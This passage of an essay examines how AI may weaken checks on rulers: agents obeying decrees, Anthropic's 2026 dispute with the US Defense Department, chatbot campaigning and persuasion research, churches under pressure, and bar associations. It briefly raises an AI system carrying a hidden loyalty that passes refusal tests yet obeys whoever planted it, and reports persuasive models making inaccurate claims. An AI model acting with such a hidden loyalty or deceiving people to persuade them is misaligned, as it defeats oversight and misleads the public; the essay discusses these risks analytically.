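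An AI agent that follows the law also provides less protection where the ruler makes the law. Marcos governed for years by decree, and an agent that followed his decrees would have helped him arrest his opponents. A soldier may refuse a cruel order even if it is legal. O'Keefe and his coauthors could reply that giving AI broad moral discretion would let its developers impose their own values on a government. A possible compromise is for agents to put constitutional rights above ordinary laws and decrees, but someone would still have to decide what a vague right requires during a fast-moving protest.

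The public would also need a way to check that the government's agents would refuse unlawful orders. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with a Cold War arms treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked identical. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. No comparable measurement can prove what an AI system will do. Testers can give it thousands of unlawful orders in advance, but a system with a hidden loyalty might refuse them all and still obey the person who planted that loyalty.

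### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Developers can also limit what customers may do with their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a US Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. It refused to let the department use the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the department insisted on being able to use the models for any lawful purpose.

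The department said it did not intend to use AI in either way, and that a private supplier should not decide how the military conducts lawful operations. The second point is a serious one, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a commander may have no time to negotiate with a supplier in an emergency. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of a person's life. A promise to stay within the law would therefore still permit a great deal of surveillance.

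On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law, so Anthropic remained excluded from defense contracts while that case continued.

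Anthropic's refusal caused the department some delay and trouble, but the military still had access to AI. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order, saying that its contract contained similar limits, and other companies also reached deals. An agreement to refuse among all the leading developers would be harder to get around, but it would also give a few companies a joint veto over an elected government.

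Congress could instead write both limits into law. That would answer the department's objection to a private company setting the rules. But to enforce the limits, courts or independent inspectors would need to see how the military was using the models, often on classified networks. If fewer people worked on those networks, fewer could report a violation.

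## Political parties that no longer need members

The politicians best placed to stop an elected leader often belong to the leader's own party. South Korea's parliament needed 200 votes to impeach President Yoon in December 2024, and the opposition held only 192 seats. The impeachment succeeded because about a dozen members of Yoon's party voted for it.

A party can restrain its leader because he needs it. If local branches choose the candidates for parliament, he cannot end a critic's career by taking her name off the list. Politicians who rose through local government or the party organization have their own supporters and expect their careers to outlast his leadership. He also needs activists to knock on doors and raise money, and they can stay home if he abandons the policies they joined for. AI threatens the activists' leverage most directly, since it can do some of their work.

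Ordinary members do not always restrain a leader. In 2016, British Labour MPs voted no confidence in their leader, Jeremy Corbyn, by 172 to 40, but party members then reelected him. Members restrain a leader mostly when they give other senior politicians a base of support that the leader does not control.

### Parties built around one leader

A personalist party exists mainly to serve its leader's career and cannot restrain that leader. *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024), by the political scientists Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright, argues that the spread of such parties is helping to erode democracy around the world.

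Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Personalist ruling parties in democracies*, treat personalism as a matter of degree. A party is more personalist the more it serves to advance the leader's career and the more control the leader has over it relative to other senior figures. They measured this by combining several indicators of the balance of power between leader and party. Their data cover the parties of elected leaders in 106 democracies from 1991 to 2020.

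*Democracy under Threat* (2023), a research summary from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that personalist ruling parties raise the risk of both sudden democratic breakdown and slow democratic decline. It explains that such parties have neither the incentive nor the capacity to resist a leader who wants more power. Politicians who owe their seats to the leader may lose them if he falls, and they have no separate organization through which to agree on a replacement. The leader's attacks on courts and other institutions then deepen polarization and weaken his supporters' commitment to democratic behavior.

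Hungary is the summary's main example. After losing the 2002 election, Viktor Orbán changed the constitution of his party, Fidesz, so that he controlled the choice of local party leaders, all parliamentary candidates and the head of the parliamentary group. When Fidesz won a large enough majority in 2010 to amend the national constitution, nobody in the party could stop him from weakening the constitutional court, the election commission and the independent media.

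Of the democracies that broke down in the 2010s, 64 percent did so because an elected leader seized more power, and 36 percent because of a coup. In a Politico article quoted by Political Wire, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright conclude that the ruling party's elites restrain such leaders more effectively than opposition parties or pro-democracy activists do.

The association may not be entirely causal. Voters often turn to a leader with his own party because they have lost faith in the established parties and courts, and that loss of faith could damage democracy whoever wins. But Orbán took control of Fidesz years before he used it to change the constitution, which fits the view that controlling the party made those changes possible. The finding also implies a limit to what the constitutional right to form parties can achieve, since a ruling party that serves one person has little reason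 to defend that right for its rivals.

### Fewer members before AI

European parties began losing members long before campaigns used AI. Ingrid van Biezen, Peter Mair and Thomas Poguntke showed in 2012 that membership had fallen in most long-established European democracies since 1980. Mair argued in *Ruling the Void* (2013) that party leaders had meanwhile moved closer to the state and away from society. Public subsidies replaced dues, television replaced local meetings, and hired consultants replaced experienced volunteers. The British Conservatives claimed well over two million members in the early 1950s and had about 130,000 by 2024.

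Some newer parties have grown, but having many members does not always give those members power. In December 2024, Reform UK claimed to have more members than the Conservatives, while its leader, Nigel Farage, still owned most of the shares in the company behind the party. AI is therefore reaching parties whose members had already lost much of their influence.

### Campaign work that AI can do

Volunteers and paid callers used to do all of a campaign's canvassing, but some campaigns now use chatbots to do part of it by text message. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that a person usually writes the opening text and the chatbot takes over when someone replies. The head of Convos, which sells these chatbots, calls his product "the greatest volunteer you've ever had". A volunteer can quit if the candidate changes position on abortion,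 but a campaign can give the chatbot the new position and keep using it.

Most people ignore campaign texts from AI chatbots. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, which led to about 400 conversations with a chatbot. If a volunteer can hold five conversations an hour, the chatbot saved the campaign 80 hours of work. A party branch with 200 activists could do that in less than half an hour. In Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, a Democratic-aligned group used Convos to text more than a million voters and had over 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, according to Deseret News (2026). At five conversations an hour, volunteers would have needed over 2,000 hours.

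Volunteers who text or phone strangers therefore have the most leverage to lose. Those who knock on doors have lost less, and AI can make them more useful. The progressive group Swing Left has its door-knockers record voice memos about their conversations, and software analyzes the memos to help campaigns adjust their messages. Parsi's campaign planned to have human callers follow up on its chatbot's conversations.

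Party members have also raised money by paying dues and asking others to give. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how much of a £1 bonus people donated to Save the Children when asked by an AI system or by one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence a person and the AI by about 21 pence. More than four months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

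If this result carries over to politics, fundraisers will lose bargaining power but donors will not. A leader who can raise small sums from strangers online can risk offending the local treasurer, but one who relies on a few rich donors, who now include AI companies and their investors, has to keep those donors happy.

Campaigns once relied on organizers who knew their neighborhoods to decide which voters to contact, and later on data analysts. Convos now scores each voter who replies from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work on the campaign). Parsi's campaign received these scores along with every conversation. Organizers are easier to replace when they are no longer the only people who know a district. Writing a different message for each voter seems to help much less than choosing whom to contact. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues,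 2025) found that customized messages written by AI were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Campaigns have long paid speechwriters, designers and advertising firms to do much of their drafting. Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* cites a survey in which 83 percent of American campaign strategists and consultants said they regularly use AI for work. These professionals may lose income, but they rarely restrained a leader, because the leader could already hire someone else.

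Policy research matters more for restraint. Party committees and allied research groups have usually written the platform, and in many parties a conference of members can amend or reject it. AI can now draft a platform in minutes. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) describes an early AI-written party platform as more of an art project than a popular movement, and describes using AI to gather and summarize what citizens want as more practical. A leader could use either method to avoid a committee that disagrees with him, but would still have to get around any party rule that requires a vote.

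Before a party nominates someone, its staff or a local committee usually looks into the person's past. AI can search years of public posts and records much faster than they can. A committee that still makes the final choice loses little power as a result. It could lose more if party headquarters ran the search and used the results to overrule local choices, since the committee would no longer know more about the candidates than headquarters did. Party leaders can also take control of nominations without AI, as Orbán did.

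### Whether chatbots can win votes

A leader who can win votes with a chatbot has less need of activists. Two studies published in December 2025 suggest that chatbots can change some minds. In one, in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election to chat with an AI model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The median conversation lasted about six minutes. On a 100-point scale, conversations about policy moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points toward Harris and Harris supporters 2.3 points toward Trump.

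Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. About a third of the chatbots' effect remained a month later. Chatbots had a much larger effect, more than 10 points, in a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, probably because fewer people had firm opinions about it.

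*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), the other study, was far larger. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and models told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Using personal information about the participant added less than half a point. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

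In 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with the best human persuaders, which neither of those studies did. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had each typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. AI moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters and 6.9 for the canvassers.

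The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

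When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore do best to hold these conversations shortly before people vote.

Nobody has yet shown that such conversations change the result of a real election. The participants were paid volunteers, and in the 2026 study they typically chatted for 14 minutes, while most recipients of campaign texts never reply. If 3 in every 100 conversations changed a vote, the 10,000 conversations in Wisconsin would have changed 300 votes out of more than a million voters contacted, which could decide a very close race but few others.

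The 2026 midterm elections do not settle the matter either. Groups spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, over 90 percent of it to support Republicans, many of whom lost. Jefferson Public Radio's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that analysts saw little effect. But the advertisements' apparent failure is weak evidence about chatbots, which can answer a voter's questions, and nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the advertisements.

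Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which chatbots tried to get people to sign real British petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI can get people to sign petitions and donate, but also that its effect on opinions may not predict its effect on actions. Parties also need people to vote and sometimes to march, which takes longer than the few seconds needed to sign a petition.

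Party members may still have an advantage over AI with people who know them. The human persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI may not outperform someone the audience already trusts. A party member who has coached the local children's soccer team for ten years is probably better at getting neighbors to vote than a text from an unknown number. If so, a leader who replaced such members with chatbots would lose votes, which gives the members some leverage over him.

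### Wilders's party and Team Mirai

The Dutch Party for Freedom (PVV), which Geert Wilders founded in 2006, has never had a general membership. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch far-right PVV falls apart, seven MPs form new party* (2026) calls Wilders its only member, while The European Conservative's *'A Black Day for the PVV' as 7 MPs Leave the Party* says the one official member is a foundation that bears his name. In either case, nobody else could vote to replace him. The PVV still became the largest party in parliament in 2023, which shows that a well-known leader could win elections without party members even before campaigns used AI chatbots.

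In October 2025 Geert Wilders' PVV lost 11 of its 37 seats. The following January, seven of its remaining 26 members of parliament demanded changes, including a formal membership. According to Anews' *Seven far-right Dutch lawmakers leave Geert Wilders' party* (2026), Wilders said they had given him until July to step down in favor of Gidi Markuszower, who led the seven. Markuszower denied trying to take over the party. Wilders refused their demands, and the seven left to form their own group.

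The rebels could only leave, whereas in a party with members they could have called for a leadership election or appealed to local branches. Dutch legislators keep their seats when they quit a party, so the PVV fell from joint largest party to fourth. But Wilders kept the party's name, its remaining 19 seats and complete control.

Local politicians were in a similar position. NL Times reports that three local PVV groups left the party within a week. The leader of one had objected when the national party told him to drop candidates he considered capable. He could not overrule the decision, so he planned to continue with a new local party.

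Japan's Team Mirai uses AI to consult the public. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and science fiction writer, founded the party in 2025 and won a seat in the upper house that July. The party published its draft manifesto online and invited anyone to discuss it with a chatbot, which turned their suggestions into proposed edits. This let people with no time for party meetings contribute to its policies and let outsiders see the suggestions the party had received.

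But people who suggest edits do not have the power of delegates at a party conference. The party can reject every suggestion, and they can do little about it except vote for someone else. Team Mirai, like the PVV, was created by its leader, which Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright treat as a warning sign. Most new parties begin this way, and many never threaten democracy. It matters more whether the party gives anyone the power to remove its founder before it wins a majority.

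### Cheaper campaigns for challengers

Cheap AI labor could also weaken leaders by helping their rivals. A new party has few volunteers and little money, so it gains more than an established party from software that answers voters or drafts policy. Saikat Chakrabarti, who ran unsuccessfully for Congress in California, had three staff members use AI to build almost all the software his campaign would otherwise have bought. Small campaigns may not need the most advanced models. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that extra training made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one from the previous year.

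Large parties can use the same tools, and they have more money to reach voters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that how many people see a message often matters more than how persuasive it is. AI companies may also gain influence over both sides by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for.

When voters use chatbots to learn about elections, unknown candidates face another difficulty that established parties rarely do. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transit board near Denver whose race chatbots did not recognize. He had to create profiles for himself and his opponents on an election website to give the chatbots information about the race.

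The strongest reason for optimism may be that AI makes it easier to leave a party. The seven Dutch rebels had seats but no campaign organization. If AI could provide much of one, more legislators could risk defying their leader, who would have to take their threats to leave more seriously. Elites would then regain some of the leverage they lose in a party without members, at least where rebels can get on the ballot under a new name and still win.

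AI may therefore make parties easier to start and leaders harder to restrain from within. While elections remain fair, voters can punish a leader whose party will not, so easier competition could be worth the weaker internal restraint. That restraint matters more once a leader has a majority large enough to rewrite the rules, because a new party needs time to win seats, while Fidesz legislators could have stopped Orbán's constitutional changes by voting against them.

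The law could preserve some restraint on party leaders. D66, the party that narrowly won the 2025 Dutch election, proposed requiring every party to have a formal membership. A list of members alone would do little, as Reform UK's early structure shows. Members would also need the right to choose candidates and replace the leader. Unlike a threat to stop canvassing, a binding vote could restrain a leader who no longer needs the members' work, but only if courts will enforce the result against a leader who may control the government.

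## Churches and other religious institutions as checks on rulers

A leader who controls his party can replace members who might restrain him. Rulers usually find it harder to replace clergy. Ferdinand Marcos chose his generals and his party's candidates, but the pope chose the archbishop of Manila.

Religious bodies have strengths besides independent leaders. Many are funded by their members' donations and own their buildings, so a government cannot ruin them by cutting a subsidy. Their members meet regularly without anyone having to call a meeting. Some answer to an authority in another country that can send money and apply diplomatic pressure. Many believers trust their clergy more than their government about what is right.

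A sermon can help people agree that a ruler has done wrong, and those attending can see who else heard it. A religious body's leverage over a ruler is less obvious, since believers rarely go on strike as a religious group. But it can withhold its approval, and in poor countries it can threaten to close schools and clinics that the state cannot replace.

### Bishops against rulers

After Chile's military coup in 1973, Catholic, Protestant and Jewish leaders set up a committee to help political prisoners and their families. General Augusto Pinochet pressed Cardinal Raúl Silva Henríquez to close it, and Silva did so at the end of 1975. Weeks later Silva opened the Vicariate of Solidarity, which did similar work as an office of the archdiocese of Santiago. Pinochet could not dissolve it without attacking the Catholic Church. The Vicariate's lawyers filed thousands of petitions for people whom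 the security forces had seized. Judges rejected nearly all of them, and police murdered a Vicariate employee in 1985. But the petitions left a record of the disappearances, which a truth commission used after Pinochet gave up the presidency in 1990.

In the Philippines, the Catholic bishops declared a week after the 1986 election that a government that had won by fraud had no moral basis to rule. The church also owned Radio Veritas when Marcos and his allies controlled most broadcasting. The station broadcast the archbishop's appeal to protect the officers who had mutinied. Soldiers wrecked its main transmitter, but too late to keep the crowds away.

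Regular worship was especially useful in Malawi, where President Hastings Banda allowed no party but his own. On 8 March 1992, priests across the country read out a letter in which the Catholic bishops criticized poverty, censorship and unfair trials. Police questioned the bishops, and the government declared the letter seditious. By then a large part of the country had heard it on the same morning and knew that others had too. Students and workers protested that spring, and foreign donors suspended most aid in May. Malawians voted for a multiparty system in 1993 and voted Banda out in 1994. The donors' decision probably mattered as much as the letter. Donors also had less reason to support Banda once the cold war was over.

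President Joseph Kabila of the Democratic Republic of the Congo stayed in office after his last term ended in December 2016. The Catholic bishops brokered an agreement to hold an election within a year, and when Kabila broke it, a committee of lay Catholics organized marches from parish churches. Security forces killed some of the marchers. Kabila finally agreed not to run, and the church sent about 40,000 observers to the election in December 2018. The bishops said that the official result, a victory for Félix Tshisekedi, did not match their observers' data. Leaked figures pointed to a win by another opposition candidate, but Tshisekedi took office anyway. The church had helped to remove a president, but it could not make the state correct the count.

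### Why some religious bodies resist

These cases are all Catholic, which partly reflects the historical record. In *God's Century* (2011), the political scientists Monica Duffy Toft, Daniel Philpott and Timothy Samuel Shah examined 78 cases of democratization since 1972. In an article for Public Discourse, they report that religion contributed strongly to 48 of them, and that national Catholic churches accounted for 36 of the 48.

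The count shows that religious bodies often took part when countries became more democratic. It cannot show how much they raised the chance of success, because it includes only successes and leaves out churches that opposed a dictator and lost. Deciding whether a contribution was "strong" also takes judgment, especially where unions, parties and foreign governments were pushing in the same direction.

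Toft, Philpott and Shah attribute some religious bodies' support for democracy to their independence from the state and their doctrine. Indonesia's main Islamic movements kept some independence under President Suharto, and Muslim leaders helped bring him down in 1998. The Catholic Church in Argentina and the Buddhist clergy in Sri Lanka were close to their governments and had little incentive to oppose them, while the Orthodox churches of the Soviet Union were too suppressed to act. The Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops from 1962 to 1965, changed Catholic doctrine by endorsing religious freedom and other human rights. Toft, Philpott and Shah credit this change with much of what Catholics later did to support democracy.

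Many bishops turned against dictators after the 1960s, and doctrine may explain that general shift. It cannot explain why Chile's bishops turned and Argentina's mostly did not, since both had the same doctrine. In *Rendering unto Caesar* (1998), the political scientist Anthony Gill attributes the difference to religious competition. Protestant churches were winning converts among the Chilean poor, so bishops who sided with a brutal government risked losing more poor members. Argentina's bishops faced less competition, so an alliance with the generals threatened their membership less.

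Gill's explanation does not easily fit Poland or the Philippines, where the Catholic Church had few serious rivals but still opposed the government. Even so, it has some support beyond Latin America. Lotfy (2023), in *Religious Institutions' Stances towards Autocratization in the Post-Third Wave Period*, studied whether 52 dominant religious institutions opposed rulers' undemocratic attempts to stay in power. Those with a stronger monopoly on religion in their country were less likely to object. Institutions that had helped bring in democracy were more likely to object, but this effect was weak where the monopoly was strong. The sample is small, so the result is only suggestive, but it implies that a church may become less willing to resist rulers if its members have no alternative to it.

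### Monks and clerics

Buddhist monks in Myanmar could deny the military a way to earn religious merit that no machine could supply. Buddhists give food to monks to earn this merit, which they believe will improve their future lives. In September 2007, after soldiers had beaten protesting monks, thousands of monks turned their alms bowls upside down and refused gifts from military personnel and their families. Tens of thousands of people joined their marches. The army then raided monasteries, arrested monks and shot protesters, and it stayed in power.

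Myanmar's monks could shame the generals, but soldiers still obeyed orders. After the army seized power again in 2021, some monks marched against it, while prominent nationalist monks supported it. Monks had also encouraged hostility toward the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Clergy can use their standing to help a government persecute people as well as to protect them.

Clerics can also take power themselves. In 1978, mosques gave opponents of Iran's shah places to meet and a network for spreading messages. After the revolution, the clerical government executed opponents and persecuted the Baha'i religious minority. According to Toft, Philpott and Shah, Catholics in Rwanda acquiesced in the 1994 genocide and to some degree took part in it.

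### A strong church and a weak one in Russia

Chilton and Versteeg write in *Freedom of Religion* that religious groups have a great capacity to defend their own rights, but in Russia that capacity varies enormously. Linos writes that for many years the Russian Orthodox Church never had to assert its rights because it was too powerful for even President Vladimir Putin to challenge.

The Russian Orthodox Church has used its position mainly to benefit itself and its ally, the Russian state. A 1997 law on religion acknowledged the church's "special role" in Russian history and also gave special mention to Islam, Buddhism and Judaism. According to ICNL's *Russian Federation Constitutional Court Decisions on Russia's 1997 Law*, many scholars think the law's restrictions on other faiths violate the constitution. Blitt writes in *Russia's Constitutionalized Civilizational Identity and the Moscow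 Patriarchate's War on Ukraine* that church leaders have unflinchingly supported Putin's justifications for the war.

Jehovah's Witnesses in Russia have the same constitutional right but almost none of the power. In 2017 the Supreme Court banned their organization as extremist, dissolved its branches and ordered the state to take their property. Phillips (2020) describes the trial of a believer named Filatov, who told the court it was convicting him for being a Christian and was then sent to prison. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the ban in 2022, but Russia ignored the ruling.

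According to Linos, the political scientist Beth Simmons thought governments were more likely to honor rights to religion than rights to a fair trial, because the people who need fair trials are few and powerless. A small, unpopular faith is in much the same position as a criminal defendant, because its organization cannot punish the government.

Small faiths do better where courts are independent. In 1943, during World War II, the US Supreme Court ruled that West Virginia could not make two Jehovah's Witness children recite the Pledge of Allegiance. Religion News Service recounts that the court was reversing a decision it had made three years earlier. American Witnesses had no more power to disrupt the country than Russian Witnesses do, but judges protected them when they were too few to protect themselves.

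### What automation would leave in place

Automation would probably weaken churches less directly than unions. A congregation does not lose members when a factory automates, and people without jobs may have more time and more reason to attend. If a general cares about earning religious merit, a monk who refuses his alms has the same power over him no matter how many robots the army owns.

But much of a church's influence over a ruler depends on other people, such as the soldiers in Manila and the workers in Malawi. If machines replaced those soldiers and workers, a bishop could still draw the same crowds, but the ruler would have less to fear from them. Churches would keep their members and much of their moral authority but lose some of their leverage.

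A church that runs schools and hospitals could lose leverage more directly. Congolese bishops can speak up partly because Catholic schools teach a large share of the country's children. If AI tutors and diagnostic software let the state provide these services cheaply, it could close the church's schools with less harm to itself. That is a long way off in a country where many villages lack electricity.

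Automation could also reduce donations. Suppose a parish has 600 households that each earn $50,000 a year and give 2 percent of it, so the parish receives $600,000. If automation halves their income, the parish loses $300,000 a year, while the priest's salary and building repairs cost as much as before. German churches would lose income quickly, because most of it comes from a surcharge on members' income tax. Older churches with land and investments could keep operating longer, and might gain if they owned shares in companies that profit from AI.

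### Worship under watch in China

Moving worship online also exposes religious bodies, because a government can monitor or block it. Zion Church, an unregistered Protestant congregation in Beijing, had grown to 1,500 members by 2018, according to The Straits Times' *China frees jailed pastor Ezra Jin*. The authorities closed its premises that year after its leaders refused to install government surveillance equipment, according to Christianity Daily's *Detained Chinese Pastor Ezra Jin Receives Bible After Legal Challenge Sets Precedent*. The church moved its services to Zoom, YouTube and WeChat, where they reportedly drew up to 10,000 people, and it gained followers in about 40 cities.

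Zion grew for several years because it had lost its building. But in September 2025, China's religious affairs administration issued a code of conduct for clergy online. Clergy may now preach online only through sites and apps run by legally established religious bodies (Luo, 2025, *China Issues Regulations on Online Conduct of Religious Clergy*). Angelus News reports that the code bans sermons by livestream, short video or online meeting outside those channels. It also bans online fundraising for places of worship and online religious training for children (AsiaNews, 2025, *Beijing sets online rules for clergy*). The administration said in a question-and-answer session that the code keeps religion online harmonious and protects the rights of clergy (translated in Cui, 2025, *NARA Explains Regulations on Online Conduct of Religious Clergy*).

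The next month, police raided homes in several cities and arrested about 30 of Zion's leaders, including its founder, Ezra Jin. The original accusation was illegal use of information networks, according to CSW's *A year after the Zion 8 were formally arrested*. Prosecutors filed charges against eight of the leaders in July 2026 without telling their lawyers, according to ChinaAid's *8 Beijing Zion Church Christians face trial as prosecutors sidestep defense attorneys* (2026).

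More recently, prosecutors have treated accepting offerings as a crime. In November 2026, a court in Xi'an tried Gao Quanfu, the 70-year-old pastor of a sister congregation, for fraud because he accepted voluntary donations. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Court Holds One-Day Fraud Trial for 70-Year-Old Pastor Over Church Donations* (2026) reports that the hearing ended without a verdict and that the eight Zion leaders now face charges of fraud, illegal business operations or both. According to HRIC (2026), a Chinese human rights group, prosecutors had recommended 12 to 13 years in prison for Gao. If a pastor commits fraud by accepting donations to an unregistered church, no such church can safely have an income.

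Officials also care about the size of congregations. Before his arrest for fraud in October 2026, another Beijing pastor was warned to lead only one church of fewer than 100 people, his wife says in Daily Excelsior's *Pastor at Beijing underground church arrested, his wife says*. To meet that limit, a congregation as large as Zion's was in 2018 would have to split into at least 16 groups, each with its own pastor. Believers could still pray together, but collective action would be much harder.

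Foreign pressure helped Jin, whose case President Trump raised when he visited Beijing in May 2026. China released him in July as what officials called a goodwill gesture, but the eight other leaders stayed in detention. Unlike Catholics, Zion's members have no foreign hierarchy that can press their case year after year, so they had to rely on a president's interest.

China's government did most of this with police officers and courts. About a hundred officers took part in the raid on the second Beijing pastor's church. AI could make such congregations easier to find by transcribing online meetings or matching faces at a doorway, so the government could watch many more of them. Registered churches face a different risk, because a government that approves every platform for preaching can also remove sermons it dislikes.

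### Nicaragua's attack on the Catholic Church

Nicaragua shows that a government can attack most of a church's strengths at once, even when the church answers to Rome. Catholic clergy sheltered protesters during the 2018 uprising, and bishops mediated talks with President Daniel Ortega, who then accused them of plotting a coup. His government expelled the Vatican's ambassador in 2022 and closed Catholic radio stations. In 2023 it restricted street processions, froze church bank accounts and seized the Jesuit university in Managua. A court sentenced Bishop Rolando Álvarez to 26 years in prison the day after he refused to go into exile. The government sent him to Rome in January 2024, and that November it expelled the president of the bishops' conference.

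The pope still appoints Nicaragua's bishops, but Ortega can decide whether they live in the country. He gained this power without advanced AI, while relying on human soldiers and police, many of them presumably Catholic. Independence from the ruler therefore protects a church only if attacking it is dangerous, and after the defeat of the 2018 protests Ortega evidently thought it was not.

### Sermons by machine

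AI could also replace some of what clergy do. In 2023, several hundred Protestants in Fürth, Germany, attended a service written largely by ChatGPT and delivered by avatars on a screen. The following year, the American group Catholic Answers introduced a chatbot called Father Justin, which claimed to be a real priest and offered a user absolution. The group dropped the title "Father" within days.

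Chatbots could help congregations that have no trained pastor, including those whose pastors are in prison. But believers might then take their questions to a chatbot at home and stop meeting one another, which would weaken their ability to check a ruler together. Union members who skip a branch meeting still share a workplace, but believers who leave a congregation may have no other tie to it. The company or government that runs the chatbot could also change how it explains scripture, and a ruler who cannot appoint bishops might find this easier to control.

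Believers may resist automated clergy more than other customers resist automation. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), Joshua Conrad Jackson, Kai Chi Yam and colleagues compared robot and human preachers at a Buddhist temple in Japan and a Taoist temple in Singapore. Visitors found the robots and the temples that used them less credible, and were less committed after hearing a robot's sermon. The robots may have seemed odd because they were new, and people may grow used to them. But the result suggests that a religious body that chooses to automate its clergy could lose members without any government interference.

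### What religious bodies have done about AI

Pope Leo XIV has made AI a main theme of his papacy. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly for Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* responded to the industrial revolution and defended workers' right to form associations. He said that AI posed similar challenges to human dignity, justice and labor. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope creates group to study artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he created a Vatican study group on AI a year later.

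Pope Leo XIV released his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. The 83-page document warns that AI may widen inequality and weaken democracy, according to Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026). PBS NewsHour's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI* (2026) reports that Leo also called for robust regulation and asked developers to put the common good before profit.

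Other religious bodies have taken positions on AI. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on it in 2023. Microsoft and IBM signed the Vatican's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* in 2020, and Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist and Hindu leaders signed it later. Its principles include transparency and fairness, but it sets no penalty for a company that ignores them.

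The Vatican has access to the AI industry. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) describes nearly a decade of private talks between church leaders and Silicon Valley executives, and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's presentation. But a company can take part in such an event without changing its products. An encyclical may help Catholics and others agree on what is wrong with a use of AI, which is the part of the problem that Malawi's bishops solved with their letter. To stop that use, someone would still have to withhold something that those responsible for it need.

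Religious bodies have some leverage over AI companies. Catholic organizations run hundreds of hospitals and thousands of schools in the United States alone, and could refuse to buy from a company that sold surveillance tools to governments. Clergy could urge engineers not to build such tools. Religious investors have already tried to use their shares. In 2019 the Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood, a group of Catholic nuns, proposed that Amazon stop selling facial recognition to governments unless its board found that the technology did not endanger rights, but the proposal won about 2 percent of the vote.

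## Bar associations and the legal profession

People on trial may be few and powerless, but their lawyers are often well organized. A bar association represents lawyers and in many countries also regulates them. Its members earn their living from people's right to hire a lawyer, so they have a stake in that right, much as a union does in collective bargaining.

A bar that controls who may practice law can protect a lawyer who sues the government, whereas a ministry with the same power could end her career. If every lawyer must join and pay dues, the bar also has its own income and avoids the free-riding that Olson described.

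Courts need lawyers' work, so lawyers can exert pressure by withholding it. In 2022, criminal barristers, who argue serious cases in England and Wales, refused to appear in court in a dispute over pay. Many trials stopped, and the strike ended after the government offered a 15 percent increase in fees. Lawyers elsewhere have used boycotts for political ends.

A bar can also say with some authority that an act is unlawful. In May 2026 a Turkish appeals court voided a convention of the CHP, an opposition party. BirGün's *15 bar associations react to absolute nullity ruling* quotes a joint statement in which regional bars called the decision "clearly unlawful". They argued that only the electoral authorities may rule on party conventions, a point most citizens could not have worked out for themselves.

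### When lawyers mobilize

In *The Legal Complex in Struggles for Political Liberalism*, Halliday, Karpik and Feeley (2007) used 16 case studies from four regions to examine whether lawyers defend political liberalism, meaning basic civil rights, a state with limited powers and a free civil society. They argue that lawyers often do more than serve paying clients. They also look beyond the bar to the "legal complex", which they define as the relations among legally trained occupations that mobilize on an issue (quoted in *Fighting for Political Freedom*, Hatcher's 2009 review of the book). Lawyers are stronger when judges support them, but judges in Chile rarely supported the Vicariate's lawyers.

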